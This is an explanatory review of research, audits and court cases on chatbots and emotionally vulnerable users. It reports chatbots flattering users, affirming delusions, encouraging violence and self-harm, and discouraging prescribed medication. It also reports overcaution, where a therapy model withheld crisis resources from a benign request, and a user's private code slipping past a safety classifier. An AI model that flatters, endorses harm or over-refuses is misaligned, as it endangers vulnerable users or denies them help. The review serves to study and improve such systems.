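Because these messages were so sensitive, two researchers checked by hand all 81 user messages that Gemini had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. The overlap between these two groups is unknown, so the chatbot may have acknowledged the feelings without doing anything protective in those three messages in anywhere from 9.8% to 43.6% of cases.

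The chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. This figure may be too high, because the researchers hand-checked only the users' messages, and in the validation sample a majority of the human raters agreed with Gemini on only three of the ten chatbot messages it had marked as facilitating self-harm.

The replies to violent statements look worse. After 82 confirmed messages about hurting other people, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. Gemini was just as unreliable on these two codes, but some of the cases are clear. One user believed that employees of an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he vowed to kill them. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

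Only three of the 19 users sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones, so the percentages describe a few people. They still add to the evidence from scripted tests, because here people at real risk received replies that acknowledged their feelings but did not protect them.

### What a sample chosen for harm leaves out

These logs can't show how common such conversations are, because everyone in the sample had reported harm. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why every remaining log contains some.

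The logs also cannot show that mirroring or affirmation caused the delusions, because there are no logs from unharmed users to compare them with. Those users probably received plenty of both too. When language models answered ordinary Reddit posts, nearly every reply contained a paraphrase.

The same problem affects the finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at the same stage. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot also talk to it for longer. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) offers the explanation that chatbots give endless reassurance without the pushback a human confidant would typically provide. That is plausible and fits the experiments on sycophancy, but the logs include no conversations with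 human confidants for comparison. The logs also contain little evidence of how users experienced the spirals. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues explored this in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026) by interviewing nine people.

### An audit of a therapy app

Slingshot AI built the app Ash for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 Ash sessions for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from the company. The users had agreed to share their data for research, so they may differ from users who hadn't.

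Ash has two safeguards. The language model that talks to the user can recommend a crisis line, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk. The audit tested both in four steps.

1. The researchers drew 10,000 sessions at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December.
2. Another language model, the judge, read each session four times and flagged possible risk. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough for a flag. In December, it took three, because the lower threshold had produced too many sessions for the clinicians to read.
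3. The researchers set aside the flagged sessions that the classifier had also caught.
4. Psychologists read the rest, and noted whether there was a real risk and whether Ash had given crisis resources anyway.

| Sessions | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
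| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Risk confirmed, and Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The classifier missed 80 sessions with a real risk, and the main model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. Nobody checked whether all 456 sessions that the classifier caught involved a real risk. If they did, it caught 85% of the real cases among those flagged. Any false alarms would lower that share. Either way, Ash would have missed far more people with the classifier alone.

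One user had made up a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like self-harm, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't trigger, but the main model used the user's earlier explanation of the code to interpret it and gave crisis resources. This is good evidence that a deployed system can detect a danger that the latest message doesn't state.

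All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut herself, and she wrote afterwards that "the urge went away". She had received crisis resources a week before and got them again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues at first described the three as edge cases but counted them as failures in their revised paper. The third shows how hard it is to score such conversations, because by her own account the user was helped.

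Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% (3 of the 800 flagged sessions). But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions, so Ash could not have failed in them. The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and Ash failed in 3 of these (3.75%). That rate may overstate the problem, since these cases were already too hard for the classifier to detect.

Neither figure covers risks that the judge missed. To look for those, psychologists read 600 random sessions without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found a real risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. This is reassuring, but six cases are very few. A system that gave resources only 60% of the time would still give them in all six about once in 21 tries.

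The audit also counted a session as a success if the user received crisis resources at any point. It didn't score whether Ash asked about immediate danger or judged the urgency correctly. Because it screened only for suicide and self-harm, it would have classed the cleaner's conversation about sleeping in a locked bathroom as free of risk.

### How ordinary users confide in chatbots

Most chatbot users are not in crisis, and many never discuss their feelings with a chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional conversations using ChatGPT's logs, a survey and a randomised trial. Language models searched more than 3 million conversations from ordinary users for 25 cues, such as a user seeking support, or the chatbot mirroring the user or using a pet name. To protect privacy,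 no person read these conversations.

The cues were spread very unevenly. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. A given cue appeared regularly for the top tenth of users on that cue, and for a few it appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people who confide in a chatbot most, and it might barely move if a change harmed only them.

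The survey, which received 4,076 replies, gave similar results. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did also showed more emotional cues in their conversations. But answering was voluntary, and only about 400 respondents could be matched to enough conversations in English.

In the trial, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial. On average, they were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some or all of these changes might have happened anyway.

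Participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence. However, the researchers set only a daily minimum for how long people talked, and lonely people may choose to talk to a chatbot more. People who discussed personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics, after adjusting for time spent. This mixed result makes it hard to advise people on whether to confide in chatbots. The study also didn't measure whether ChatGPT understood participants correctly.

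### When people ask what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covered a narrower group, people who asked the company's chatbot what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user. About 38,000 of the remaining conversations, or 6%, were requests of this kind. Another automated grader checked for sycophancy, such as excessive praise or giving way when challenged.

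Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests but about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In many of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Someone who asks whether her partner is manipulating her may feel completely understood by a reply that says he "definitely" is, but the chatbot can't know whether that's true.

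Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back against what it said, compared with 9% of the others. This complicates the case for letting users correct a chatbot's misreadings. A counsellor should change her mind if the cleaner tells her that she is scared rather than hurt, but a chatbot shouldn't agree that a user's friendly colleague must be in love with him just because he insists on it. The two conversations can look much alike in a log, which often doesn't contain the evidence that would show who is right.

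A better system can sometimes find that evidence earlier in the conversation. One user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy, and the model reversed its answer when the user objected. Anthropic gave part of the conversation to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described having anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

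The 9% and the figure of more than 70% from the 19 users' logs measure different things. Anthropic reported the share of conversations with excessive agreement, while Moore's team reported a share of messages and also counted reflective summaries. The models and the users differed too. Anthropic used a version of Claude as the grader and checked only a small subset of its decisions by hand. The company also can't tell from transcripts what users did after getting the advice.

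### Estimates of how many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, estimates the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, the round figure in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

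| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit) | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added up. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the trouble, since many suicidal people have never used it. The table omits people like the cleaner, who are in danger but show none of the signs OpenAI was looking for.

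OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't give the original rate. If the rate fell from 20% to 7%, tens of thousands more people a week would still get inadequate replies than if it fell from 2% to 0.7%. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an automated test rated 91% of the new model's replies as adequate, up from 77%. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect score would depend partly on whose judgement the test followed.

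### Why rare dangers are hard to count and catch

A detector can classify almost every conversation correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose a company scans one million conversations, of which 0.15% involve a user at risk. Its detector flags 90% of these (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). The example is invented, but the 0.15% is OpenAI's figure for users, applied here to conversations.

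| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses 150 people and raises 9,985 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms (1,350 of 11,335) are real. It wrongly flags just 1% of safe conversations, but these outnumber risky ones 666 to 1.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common the risk is. In the random sample from Ash, where 1% of sessions involved a real risk, six of the judge's 11 flags were correct. At that 1% rate, 48% of the invented detector's alarms would be real. A detector that works well in a therapy app may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a general chatbot, even if its error rates are the same.

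False alarms also distort estimates of how common a danger is. The hypothetical detector flags 1.13% of conversations, so a company that reported its raw count would give a figure more than seven times the true rate. OpenAI similarly compares its task to testing for a rare disease, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company's systems fail to block something they should have, the classifier has usually underestimated how serious it was. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but also cause more false alarms.

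A second check can improve the tradeoff between false alarms and missed people. Ash's classifier has a fast first stage that catches as much as possible, then a slower language model that reviews the results. Suppose a second stage in the invented example kept 95% of the real alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones. About 1,283 real and 999 false alarms would remain, so 56% would be real, but the company would miss about 218 people instead of 150.

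How much a false alarm matters depends on what the chatbot does next. If it asks, "Are you safe tonight?", nearly 10,000 people get an unnecessary question, and most would probably not mind. More of them would mind if it stopped the conversation and showed a crisis number. An alarm that is right 12% of the time is far too unreliable to justify calling the police.

Excessive caution can also make a chatbot less helpful. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash's model, without the app's other safeguards, for the best online resources for someone who has been having suicidal thoughts, a question a worried friend might reasonably ask. The model answered directly in only 25 of 100 attempts, while three versions of GPT-5 did so in 84 to 100.

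The 150 missed people are harder to find than the false alarms because the detector didn't flag their conversations. A company could have clinicians read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but they would have to read about 6,600, on average, to find one person at risk.

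## What users, clinicians and court cases report

The hospital cleaner's log would record that she thanked the chatbot, but not what she thought it had understood. Researchers can learn that only by asking users.

### What users say in interviews

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users in the summer of 2025 about what empathy meant to them and whether they had found it in a chatbot. Their definitions covered five things: understanding someone, resonating (feeling the same emotion), caring, expressing support, and helping. Most thought that chatbots could understand, express support and help, but couldn't resonate or care. Almost all described a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation. One said that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in it because that makes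 it more comforting.

These users knew they were talking to a chatbot, as did the Replika users with their dual consciousness, so their answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that users are simply fooled. But they could still be wrong about how well the chatbot had understood them, and that mistake could hurt the cleaner.

Users had fairly good reasons for thinking chatbots understood them. They looked for replies that did more than repeat their words, remembered details, asked insightful questions or named a feeling they hadn't mentioned. A named feeling is better evidence of understanding than a paraphrase because the user can compare it with what she feels. But she can't check this way for a danger that neither she nor the chatbot has mentioned.

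Some interviewees also considered a chatbot empathic when it listened without offering solutions or referring them elsewhere. This is a problem for designers who want a chatbot to direct users to outside help. If it gave the cleaner the number of a domestic violence service, she might find it less empathic just when it had most accurately identified her situation. Feeling understood also led people to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so the study can't show how common that perception is among users.

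Other users dislike chatbots' attempts at empathy. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of an American technology company discussed a stressful situation at work with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot took them through 11 questions and acknowledged their answers. One participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another thought it was "trying too hard". A third could tell it was a bot but felt it was "trying to be understanding". The researchers hadn't asked about empathy, so nobody knows how many of the other participants shared either view.

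One participant objected that the chatbot "assumes that all the people involved in the situation are reasonable", when the other team had already shown that it wasn't. The participant noticed this misreading because the chatbot's questions revealed its assumption. But another participant was frustrated by questions they felt they had already answered, so asking more questions won't help much if the chatbot doesn't use the answers.

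On average, participants' stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so some or all of the drop may have come from writing the problem down, which several participants compared to keeping a journal.

Yang and colleagues interviewed nine people who described their own experiences as delusional spirals. They often began by using a chatbot for practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories, which the chatbot strongly validated. Several came to believe it was "sentient" or "alive", so knowing at the start that a chatbot is software may not protect someone through months of conversation. Some interviewees lost sleep or money, and some pursued patents on ideas they had developed with the chatbot.

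Interviews like these provide accounts of what people believed while they were typing, which the coded transcripts of affected users lack. But the nine interviewees had since come to regard their conversations as harmful, and they may now remember those beliefs differently.

### How many people seek support

Surveys give very different figures for how many people use chatbots for their mental health. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of secondary school students in England. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a nationwide survey of teenagers, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) cites one of British adults.

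| People surveyed | Date | Used chatbots for mental health support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 24,000 secondary school students in England | Reported November 2026 | 2.7% |
| Almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 | Cited June 2026 | 25% |
| UK adults | October 2025 | More than a third |

The two figures for young people differ by a factor of nine. The surveys' different age groups could hardly explain so large a gap, and the wording of the questions probably matters more. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might say yes to one question about "support" and no to another. Who was surveyed also matters. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives a range of roughly 25% to 50% across several studies, but the American studies surveyed only people who already used chatbots.

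Nearly all the English students who used chatbots for support were also getting help from friends, family or professionals. This is some evidence against the worry that feeling understood by a chatbot stops young people from telling anyone else. But about two-thirds of them still wanted more support, and the survey can't show whether any had put off asking for it.

In January 2026, the psychiatrist Roy Perlis and colleagues published a survey of more than 20,000 American adults. People who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms than those who didn't. The survey measured AI use and symptoms at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Heavy use might make people depressed, for instance by replacing time with friends, or depressed people might turn to AI because they have nobody to talk to at night. Something else, such as losing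 a job, might also cause both. Adjusting for factors such as age and income removes only the differences that researchers measured. The survey also counted AI use of every kind, most of which has nothing to do with feeling understood.

An experiment can show whether AI use affects mood because the researchers change how much people use it. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Stanford-led experiment in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks. They felt less lonely and interacted with more people in person. The experiment measured loneliness rather than depression, but it is evidence that AI use contributes to low mood. Participants knew they had given up AI, though, and may have expected to feel better. Most had used it mainly for everyday work tasks, so the benefit may have come from asking colleagues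 for help again rather than from no longer confiding in a chatbot.

### Protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again. Many of the protesters said they had lost a companion that understood them. They had nothing obvious to gain by pretending, so the protests are good evidence that people really felt understood and valued the feeling.

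The protests are much weaker evidence that GPT-4o understood people better than its successors. In Keeman and Keeman's scenarios, the newer models scored about as well for empathy and better for detecting crises. The protesters may have missed a familiar style or being agreed with. GPT-4o affirmed users considerably more often than GPT-5.4 did in the replayed conversations, so someone used to it might well feel less understood by a newer model. The protests also don't show how common the feeling was. OpenAI said before the retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although by then most people couldn't use it without paying.

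People have grieved over much simpler systems. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study of 25 people who used Replika when it ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Updates and glitches destroyed their trust, and some mourned the relationship and ended it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a newer study in which users also grieved when their companions' personalities changed. Grief can't be a sign that a system understood its users well, since people grieved over a Replika based on GPT-2.

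### Psychiatric records

Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for mentions of chatbots. The notes of 126 patients mentioned them, and the psychiatrists judged 38 of these cases compatible with harm. Eleven of the 38 involved delusions, six suicidality or self-harm, and five eating disorders. Some patients had used chatbots to count calories or look up suicide methods, which has little to do with validation. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

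Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots appear to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions, and that using them is risky for people with severe mental illness. His warning seems sensible, but the patients' notes can't establish the cause because they don't show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. Clinicians also didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so both harmful and helpful use will be missing from the notes.

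*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at an American medical centre. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, the search found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose notes described a chatbot making it worse. That is 0.013%, close to the 0.020% of Danish patients with chatbot-related delusions. Both figures are probably too low, since a case counts only if the patient mentions the chatbot and the clinician writes it down.

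The raters judged that in 18 of the 28 cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, and that in only three it had set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. Yet 17 of the patients were having their first psychotic episode. These results suggest that the risk is greatest early in an illness, when perhaps no one, including the user, has recognised it. Most of the cases (24) came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but chatbot use was also growing quickly then. The raters had only clinicians' notes, so they couldn't check what the chatbots had actually written.

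### A man who asked about mania

Shah and Morrin had access to their patient's conversation with ChatGPT-4o. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week, he slept a total of about five hours in six nights and talked at length with the chatbot. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

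The chatbot told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania "usually comes with a loss of insight" and that he, by contrast, was checking in and wanted care. His question might have helped him recognise that he was manic, but the reply gave him a reason to think he wasn't. The chatbot sensibly advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice, and doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act.

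The transcript shows that ChatGPT affirmed his delusions and played down the possibility of mania. It is unknown whether this made him more ill, and Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause. He recovered over several weeks in hospital, with a care plan that barred him from using chatbots. He later wrote that he had become attached to the chatbot and had ignored his family, friends and doctors. He also thought that newer versions of ChatGPT seemed "a bit more robotic", possibly the same change that the protesters were mourning, and hoped that this would protect people like him.

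*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, which began without recreational drugs of this kind. A woman came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something," according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. She had no history of psychosis, but UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that she had several risk factors. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

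### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. The complaint quotes ChatGPT telling him that his brother knew only the version of him that he let people see, but that it had "seen it all". If the quotation is complete and in context, ChatGPT claimed to understand him better than his brother did.

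The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm. On this account, the company detected the danger but failed to act on it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that the company blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

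OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied causing it. In its answer to the court that November, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. On the day of the lawsuit, the company had published a blog post about improving its safeguards, which it acknowledged can become less reliable in long conversations.

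Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still, in other messages, talk someone out of confiding in his mother. The number of referrals matters less than their timing and context, which only the full transcript can show. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but they don't excuse poor replies, because people with such a history most need good ones.

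No court had decided these questions when the latest reports appeared. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases, including the Raines', be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen. Lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

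### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship, and that nothing in the app referred him for help when he wrote about suicide. In their last exchange, as quoted in the complaint, he told the chatbot he would come home to it, and it urged him to.

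Within the role-play, "coming home" was affectionate, and the chatbot replied with affection. Someone who remembered his earlier messages about suicide could have read it as a warning. Chatbots have missed similar hints in tests with scripted users, so the alleged failure is plausible. Nobody can know from the transcript whether a different reply would have saved him.

Character.AI expressed condolences and added safety measures, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline. In court it argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

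Lawsuits and news stories overrepresent the worst outcomes, much as the 19 users' logs did. But they can reveal private conversations that researchers would not otherwise see. If the California cases reach trial, the two sides will have to argue over whole transcripts rather than chosen excerpts.

### Whether users are really attached

Garcia's lawsuit, the protesters and the patient all describe people as attached to a chatbot. To examine whether research supports that word, the clinical psychologist Onour Impram and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They found that none established true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, 2 December 2026).

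Attachment theory has a strict definition of attachment, in which a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction requires something like losing control of a habit, or continuing despite real harm. Talking to a chatbot every night for reassurance doesn't by itself meet either standard. Grief over GPT-4o fits the attachment criterion of suffering when separated, but it doesn't show that the model had helped anyone to explore the world with more confidence.

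The review doesn't show that attachment or addiction never happens. It covered only 12 studies and isn't presented as exhaustive, and the records of its original search hadn't survived. Other researchers read the evidence differently. Harvard D3 summarises an argument that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects" because they offer constant affirmation and little risk of rejection. It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries and identified three kinds of addiction, centred on role-play, companionship and the endless pursuit of information.

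Feeling close to a companion chatbot is only part of attachment, and people who post about being addicted may or may not have lost control of their use. Researchers could better test for attachment and addiction by following new users for a year and asking whom they turn to first when something goes wrong and what happens when they try to stop using the chatbot.

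## Trials of changes to the design

Developers can try to make users' sense of being understood more reliable by changing a model's training, its instructions or the safeguards around it. Researchers have tested a few of these changes directly, but the evidence on others comes from studies designed to answer different questions.

### Training models to be warmer

Many developers train their chatbots to sound friendly and empathetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this training changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies.

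The original and warm versions answered the same questions. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher on every test, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026), most models call the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

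The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average in its results is 7.4 points. Still, the pattern is worrying because sad users are the most likely to want a warm reply.

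Retraining alone did not cause the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on curt, neutral rewrites of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the errors.

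The study measured whether models got facts right, not whether they read people correctly. The hospital cleaner made no false claim for a warm model to agree with, so the result has little bearing on her case. It is more relevant to the man who believes his neighbours are poisoning his water. All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more elaborate training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

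### Turning statements into questions

An easier approach is to change the model's input rather than the model itself. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements. For example, "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" became "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds." GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two of these models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

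Answers to statements were more sycophantic than answers to questions, which showed almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy rose further when the user sounded more certain, and it was higher with "I am convinced" than with "the user is convinced".

The researchers then tested rewriting each statement as a question before answering it. In one version the same model did both, while in the other one model rewrote the statement and passed only the question to a second model to answer. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model, in which a lower number means less sycophancy. The last column converts these into the odds, compared with the control, of scoring above any given level.

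| Instruction | Estimate | Odds relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control (repeat the statement, then answer) | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Same model rewrites and answers | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Separate model rewrites | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Rewriting worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The absolute gains were probably modest, though, because the median score across the study was only 1 out of 15. Dubois and colleagues also tested only single messages, using a model to write them and models to do the grading.

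Despite the title, this method doesn't ask the user anything. If the cleaner's message were rewritten this way, the second model might receive only "Is it fair to take a worker off nights without asking?" That question leaves out that she was crying and adds nothing about her evenings. The researchers warn that rewriting can change a user's meaning, and that reducing sycophancy too aggressively may make replies less empathic when someone needs support. The method seems better suited to "I'm convinced I should stop my medication" than to a message about grief.

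### Six changes and the cleaner

Designers have other options, which the table applies to the cleaner with invented replies.

| Change | What she might have read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before affirming | "I'm sorry. What did working nights mean for you?" | Can feel like an interview |
| Offer a restatement to correct | "Is the worst part that nobody asked you, or is it losing the nights?" | The chatbot may give way when it was right |
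| Validate the feeling but not the belief | "No wonder you're upset. I don't know why they changed the rota." | Can sound evasive to someone who has been wronged |
| Run a separate risk detector | Nothing new until she mentions sleeping in a locked bathroom | False alarms |
| Hand over to a person | After the bathroom message, an offer to connect her to a domestic violence service | Staff time and loss of privacy |
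| State the limits | "I only know what you've told me." | Easy to ignore |

**Asking first** is the only one of these changes likely to have brought up her partner on the first evening, and an open question would have done so without the chatbot guessing that he existed. The evidence for it is indirect. Therapists ask far more questions than chatbots do, and most users of the PAIR agent valued its follow-up questions, but neither finding shows that asking first makes a chatbot's reading of the user more accurate. Some users also resent questions they feel they have already answered, so a sensible rule would be to ask only when the answer could change the reply. Her answer to "What did working nights mean for you?" could change it, but her answer to "How does that make you feel?" probably wouldn't, since she has already said that she can't stop crying.

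Correcting a chatbot's restatement takes a user less effort than answering an open question, but it helps only if the chatbot keeps to the correction, which PAIR did not always do. Chatbots also commonly give in too easily. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that curbing this tendency can leave models less able to revise their answers when they should.

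One solution is for the chatbot to treat corrections about a user's own feelings differently from corrections about other people's intentions. The cleaner knows better than any chatbot whether she is hurt or frightened, so it should usually accept what she says about that, but it need not defer to her in the same way about what her manager intended. There are exceptions even for a user's own state of mind, because a suicidal person may deny being suicidal.

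**Validating a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it** has somewhat better support. In Li and Shih's experiment, validation slightly reduced users' anger even though the chatbot was questioning the reasons for that anger. In the replayed conversations with deluded users, GPT-5.4 affirmed people but rarely endorsed a delusion. The warmth study suggests that chatbots don't automatically keep the two separate, and that training for warmth can make them worse at it.

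Endorsement can also be hard to spot. Stanford Report (2026) describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It never said the user was right, so a filter for praise or open agreement might have missed the reply.

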